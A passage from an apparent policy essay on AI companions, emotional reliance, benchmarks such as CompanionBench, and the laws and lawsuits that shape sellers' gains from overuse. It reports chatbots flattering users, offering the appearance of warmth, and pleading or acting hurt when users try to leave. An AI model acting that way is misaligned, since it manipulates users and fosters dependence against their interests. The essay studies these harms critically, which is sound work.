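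Anthropic's stated aim for Claude is very close to reflective preference. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values in training, accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

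Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations feeling better off, which is an easier test because a chat can lift someone's mood without doing them any lasting good. The constitution contains no measurements, but Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude falls short, for example in the system cards it publishes with its models.

### The published results on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the most detailed results. OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad replies to users who show signs of unhealthy attachment, such as preferring ChatGPT to the people in their lives. It then updated GPT-5 and compared it with earlier models.

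| Check | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | 97% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 50% for the August version |
| Clinicians' grading of 507 replies | 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| Estimate from real conversations | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the standard |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations on purpose, so the August version wasn't failing half of its emotional conversations with real users. The clinicians' result is smaller than the automated one, although the two used different comparisons. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they graded. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide closely, not that clinicians would approve of 97% of its replies.

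None of the three checks shows what happened to the users. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers warmly that it is there to add to what other people give them, not to replace it, and that they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply follows the rule about real-world ties and also invites another message. A good therapist might ask the same question, but a grader can't tell from one reply whether the user ends up calling a friend or chatting for another hour.

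Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard tests before each release. This closes part of the testing gap that the GPT-4o update exposed. But the test checks whether replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment, so a model can pass without benefiting its users.

### What the benchmarks score

Outside researchers have built their own tests, including *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a set of 368 prompts based on psychological theory and on what users say about their companions. *INTIMA* sorts models' replies into those that reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries, or do neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). The models differed in which sensitive topics they handled with more distance.

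Those models are now old, and the categories don't separate good replies from bad ones. Comforting a grieving user may reinforce companionship and also be what they need. Kaffee and colleagues accept that both support and boundaries matter for well-being, so a company that trained its model only to maintain boundaries would be misusing the test.

The more recent *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to distinguish real support from the appearance of warmth. It tested 28 chatbots in Chinese and English, using a simulated user trained on real conversations. The simulated user has secrets at three depths and shares the deeper ones only if the chatbot earns its trust. In one scenario, a woman is terrified of getting married because she fears losing control of her life. If the chatbot says that her fear is normal and that the couple will be so happy, it sounds warm, but she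 withdraws. She tells it more if it shows that it has understood her, by saying that marriage seems to her like giving up her say in her own life.

Three AI models from different companies grade each conversation on ten skills. The most common failure across the 28 chatbots was offering warmth instead of real support. Many were also weak at challenging the user constructively. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, which suggests that playing an immersive character and being a good companion are different skills.

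This benchmark is a better test of a good conversation than of a good relationship. Every conversation lasts exactly 20 turns, so a chatbot can't score higher by ending one sooner. None of the 42 abilities on the graders' checklist is about letting the user go or encouraging other friendships. Training a companion to draw out deeper secrets could also backfire, because a manipulative companion would do the same. The weak correlation (0.25) between how deeply the simulated user confided and a chatbot's overall score gives some protection against this.

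A good benchmark for companions would need to run for months, include goodbyes, and check on the user's life afterwards. Simulated users can help test how a companion handles goodbyes, but they can't show whether using it causes people to lose touch with their friends.

### A good bond or a captive one

Assistants are the easier case because most people want them to finish a task. A company can train an assistant on whether the task succeeded and use written principles to stop it from becoming needlessly intimate. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from OpenAI's model-behaviour team, describes a default personality that is warm but doesn't seek emotional bonds. The Oxford trial suggests that this reduces helpfulness only slightly.

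Assistants still need some of the tests designed for companions. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed started by asking a chatbot for help with work or study, then drifted into personal matters. One noticed the shift only when they wondered why a conversation had upset them so much. An assistant trained purely to complete tasks might respond badly when a conversation turns personal.

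A company can't simply train attachment out of a companion model, because customers are paying for attachment. The training target has to distinguish users who come to want and like their companion more from users who come to want it more but like it less. Nearly a quarter of participants in the Oxford trial were in the second group.

A captive bond should show up when the user tries to do something else. Researchers could check whether the companion accepts a goodbye, whether it lets the user disagree without punishing them, and whether the user would choose it again after a week away. A companion could be as affectionate as its user likes if it does well on these measures. Poor results would indicate a problem even if users rate the companion highly and pay for it for years.

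Some of the researchers and companies at the Stanford workshop that Linthicum describes favoured a stricter aim, that companions should be practice for human relationships and not a replacement. This suits a shy student, whose companion has succeeded if they make friends and stop using it, but it suits a housebound widower less well. If he talks to his companion every evening, enjoys it, and sees his daughter as often as before, it would be strange to train the model as if it had failed because he hasn't joined a club. A drop in how often users see other people is a better warning sign than the lack of an increase.

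### Who decides what users would endorse?

A company that trains on written principles decides what is good for its users, and many adults would object to that. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much intimacy companions should foster and about where protecting adults turns into paternalism.

A company can't really avoid choosing which of a user's preferences to train on, though. If it trains on thumbs-ups, it teaches the model to favor what the user wants in the moment over what they had planned earlier, even if it didn't mean to.

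The main question is whose judgment the company uses about what is good for users. OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and self-actualization. It has also said it judges ChatGPT by whether "someone we love" could safely turn to it for support, which is closer to using the family's judgment than the user's. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues appeal to humanity's accumulated wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life, which treats flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive and moralizing as disrespectful. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend basing them on human rights law. That would give the principles a source outside the company,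 but human rights law offers little guidance on whether two hours a night with a companion is too long.

Verdicts and advance goals are less paternalistic because they come from the users themselves, although a company that relied on them would still have to choose which questions to ask.

Too much caution also hurts people, as Chen and Hiniker's interviews showed. Askell and colleagues warn that a rule such as always recommending professional help could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. In its rulebook, OpenAI relies partly on the market to prevent excessive caution, predicting that developers who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition probably does punish companies for being too strict, but much less reliably for being too indulgent.

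The objection has less force for children, and OpenAI applies extra safeguards to teenagers, including on romantic role-play.

Personality settings let each adult choose the companion they want, and they work well for tone, such as how often a chatbot jokes. But most people never change a default, so the company is still choosing for them. A single warmth setting may also increase flattery, even for users who want a kind companion that tells them the truth.

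It also matters when people choose. A user who turns up a companion's affection at midnight is choosing while they want to keep chatting. The company could let users make the companion more restrained immediately but wait a day before applying any change that makes it clingier. Users would still decide, but they would make the riskier choice outside a conversation.

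## Which laws and liabilities change what sellers gain from overuse?

In Kőszegi's model, firms can't sell restraint if a tempted customer can go to a rival, so a company that makes its companion less clingy may lose users to one that doesn't. A law that binds every seller removes this problem.

Meta made a similar argument in August 2026, when it settled claims by American states that Facebook and Instagram were designed to hook children. *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (Meta, 2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the $18 billion settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta would then tighten its own limits too.

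TikTok agreed to a similar settlement with Alabama in September, paying $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. Meta has a selfish reason to want such rules, since it would lose fewer teenagers to its rivals. Its position also fits Ichihashi and Kim's finding that competing platforms can sometimes earn more under a shared cap on addictiveness.

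### A fine is not a price

A rule can reduce overuse by changing what users know, what they can do, or what the seller earns when they keep using the product. Only the last change removes the seller's reason to prolong use.

Meta's payments are large, but the guaranteed part doesn't depend on how long teenagers use its apps. Spread over ten years, $18 billion is at most $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports as $201 billion.

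The time limits do affect what Meta earns from overuse. Teenagers in the participating states get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and they need a parent's permission to turn the limit off. While the limit is on, Meta loses the revenue from adverts it would have shown them after two hours. The limit doesn't cover direct messages. The settlement also doesn't ban infinite scroll, so Meta can still design its feeds to fill the two hours.

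### K.G.M. v. Meta

Lawsuits can make overuse less profitable if companies expect to pay for the harm it causes. A 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. brought the first social media addiction case to reach a jury. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia.

American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided this protection by attacking the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The companies blamed abuse at home and pointed out that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

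On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It had to decide only that the apps were a substantial factor in her illness, not that they were the only cause. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes $4.2 million of the total and Google's YouTube owes $1.8 million. The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta's appeal was still pending in November.

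Meta earns $4.2 million in about 11 minutes, so the verdict matters because of the number of similar cases. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts over 3,000 each in a California state proceeding and a federal one. If Meta paid $4.2 million in each of 6,000 cases, the total would be about $25 billion, or an eighth of its annual revenue.

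Nobody knows how close the real figure would be. The K.G.M. trial was meant to be one of several test cases that would help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth, but companies have settled later test cases, often on confidential terms. The proposed figures in the states' case were even further apart. The judge called the states' proposed penalty of $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and Meta's figure of $4 million "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

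Liability also deters severe harm better than ordinary overuse. A family can sue over a child's breakdown, but someone who loses an hour of sleep every night has a claim too small to be worth a lawyer's time. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives companies good reason to protect their most vulnerable users, but much less reason to reduce overuse among millions of others.

### Suits against chatbot makers

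A chatbot company probably has a weaker claim than a social network to the legal protection for hosting users' posts, because the chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following intense conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Figueroa notes that the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before the court had ruled on the merits, including whether Character.AI's design was defective. The company still had to pay for lawyers and presumably for the settlement.

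The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent. Seven more suits followed in November, most of them about adults. OpenAI denies causing Raine's death and has argued in court that he misused ChatGPT. These suits are more directly relevant to training than K.G.M.'s because the plaintiffs describe flattery and simulated intimacy as design choices. A verdict against OpenAI would give companies a financial reason to test for both before releasing a model.

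### What the companion laws require

California and New York have laws in force on companion chatbots. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, but the EU has no law specifically on companions.

| Rule | Main requirements | Effect on the gain from overuse |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Tell users it is an AI if they might think otherwise; have a plan for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Little |
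| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Tell all users it is not human, at the start and every three hours; refer suicidal users to crisis services | Little |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Remind users to pause after two hours; let them leave when they ask; do not design a service to cause addiction | Potentially large |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, applied since February 2025 | Do not use manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm | Large, but only for serious cases |

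The American laws mainly require companies to inform users. Someone who planned to spend half an hour with a companion but stayed for two would leave before the three-hour reminder. A Californian harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and New York can fine companies up to $15,000 a day, but a company can avoid both penalties and still keep people talking all evening.

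An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from encouraging more engagement or giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, applied the idea to minors and targeted companions that act lonely or hurt when a young user tries to leave.

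China's draft comes closest to regulating what sellers gain from overuse. Its ban on obstructing users who want to leave would cover many of the replies that De Freitas and his co-authors recorded when users said goodbye. The draft also requires separate consent before a company trains a model on users' conversations, which would limit the data companies can use to teach models what keeps people talking. But a company could ask everyone for consent when they sign up, and most people would probably agree.

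In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, the law mainly covers services that spread content between users, so it may not apply to private conversations with an AI companion.

None of the rules in the table explicitly forbids a company to reward engagement in training. A ban that covered only the reward signal would be easy to get around, because a company could still release whichever version won an A/B test on retention. To work, the ban would also have to cover release decisions, and someone would have to check them. The Meta settlement is a possible model because it gives an independent auditor access to internal documents and raw data. However, the public probably won't see the audit reports, as Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity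 Institute told Bansal and Hendrix.

### Protecting minors leaves most of the revenue alone

Most of the strict rules apply only to minors. Australia bars under-16s from major social media platforms, and New York's SAFE for Kids Act prohibits algorithmic feeds for under-18s without parental consent. The case for treating minors differently is fairly strong. Allcott and colleagues suggest that young people may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems. Young people may also have no settled view of how much use is good for them, so voluntary limits might achieve little.

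But Allcott and colleagues measured self-control problems in adults, with an average age of 34. Rules that cover only minors leave companies free to profit from these problems.

Character.AI may have lost little business when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Before the change, it said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18. Some teenagers had surely lied about their age, and the company expected to lose users, but it is unclear how much use or revenue it lost. If teenagers were less likely than adults to subscribe, it probably lost a smaller share of its revenue than of its users.

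Limits on children may still reduce what companies earn from them as adults if people form habits early, and each year without a companion could lower those earnings further. The K.G.M. jury saw an internal Meta document stating that to win with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens".

### Limits, defaults, taxes and portability

**Mandatory limits** do most to remove the gain from overuse because they directly prevent it. Finland's compulsory gambling limits seem to have helped, but results for video games are less encouraging. In 2023, David Zendle and colleagues reported no clear fall in heavy play after China restricted minors' gaming time in 2019. Their data didn't separate minors from adults, which could hide an effect, but the rule clearly didn't change the market much.

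**Default settings** affect far more people than optional tools do, as Instagram found when it tested hiding like counts, and they still leave adults free to choose. A default limit on companion use would reduce what the seller earns from people who don't change it, but would also give the seller a reason to encourage people to turn the limit off.

Making users wait a few minutes before they can extend a time limit could help. Allcott and colleagues explain that if temptation fades quickly, people who have to wait will choose more as they would when planning ahead. Users can immediately lift most of the limits built into phones. The best length for the delay is still an open question, and an attached user might spend the wait missing the companion.

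**A tax on use** could change the seller's incentives even if it is too small to change users' behaviour directly. In the earlier example, users pay $20 a month for a companion and the seller pays 10 cents an hour for computing. Suppose the government adds a tax of 10 cents an hour and the seller doesn't raise its price.

| Subscriber | Hours per month | Total profit without tax | Total profit with tax |
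|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 20 | $72 | $64 |
| Attached heavy user | 60 | $112 | $64 |
| Attached light user | 20 | $144 | $128 |

With the tax, the heavy user is worth no more to the seller than the light user, despite staying subscribed twice as long. The seller still gains from attachment, but the tax makes attachment without long hours much more attractive. An advertiser that gained 5 cents from an extra hour would now lose 5 cents. A seller charging by the message would still gain 40 cents, so removing its incentive would take a much higher tax or a different rule.

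The closest evidence on taxing time spent comes from a study in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their social media use. People responded to the price on their time, but the study doesn't show how companies would redesign a product if they were taxed. A tax would also fall on hours that people are glad to have spent, and it would be hard to justify for an assistant, where a long session may mean a long piece of work.

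**Data portability** would let users take their companion's memories to a rival seller. That would make a clingy companion easier to leave, so it could reduce what the seller gains from attachment. V. Brian Viard found in 2007 that American phone companies cut prices to business customers once they could keep their toll-free numbers when they switched. But lower prices don't address a user's self-control problem, and portability would make it just as easy to leave a companion that enforces a bedtime. Portability would work best alongside a limit that every seller has to follow.

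### Objections to regulation

Many adults don't need protection. Many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were content with their phone use, and a strict limit would restrict people like them without helping them. This is a good argument for defaults that adults can change, but a weaker one against banning companions from pleading with users who want to leave, because few people would choose in advance to be pleaded with.

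In the United States, the right to free speech may block some of these rules. Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the laws states have proposed, and that settlements let governments obtain restrictions they couldn't impose by law, leaving the people affected, including children, little chance to object. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports the same concern from other critics. But Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta, by asking a court to approve the terms, had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design.

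The form of a rule on chatbots may greatly affect how easily it can be defended against a free-speech challenge. A ban on using return visits as a reward signal might be easier to defend than a ban on saying "please don't go," because it restricts how a company builds a product rather than the words the product uses. A tax on hours applies whatever the companion says, though a company could still argue that it burdens speech.

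Regulation could also take comfort away from lonely people, including those who use chatbots because they can't afford therapy. Figueroa mentions a group of Chinese women who were distressed when a "boyfriend app" closed abruptly in 2023. A small company that couldn't afford to follow a new rule might close just as abruptly. Rules that apply first to new users, or give existing users time to adjust, would do less damage than a sudden cutoff.

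Finally, users may move to apps that ignore the rules. An expert quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) said determined teenagers could find ways around Meta's limits. Regulators would struggle to monitor all of the more than 300 companion apps on the market, and the users most attached to their companions would have the strongest reason to look for one that regulators had missed. App stores could block some of these apps, but not websites abroad.

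People can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no regulator could enforce a time limit. Such a model might be clingy if its developer trained it that way, but nobody would earn anything from its overuse.
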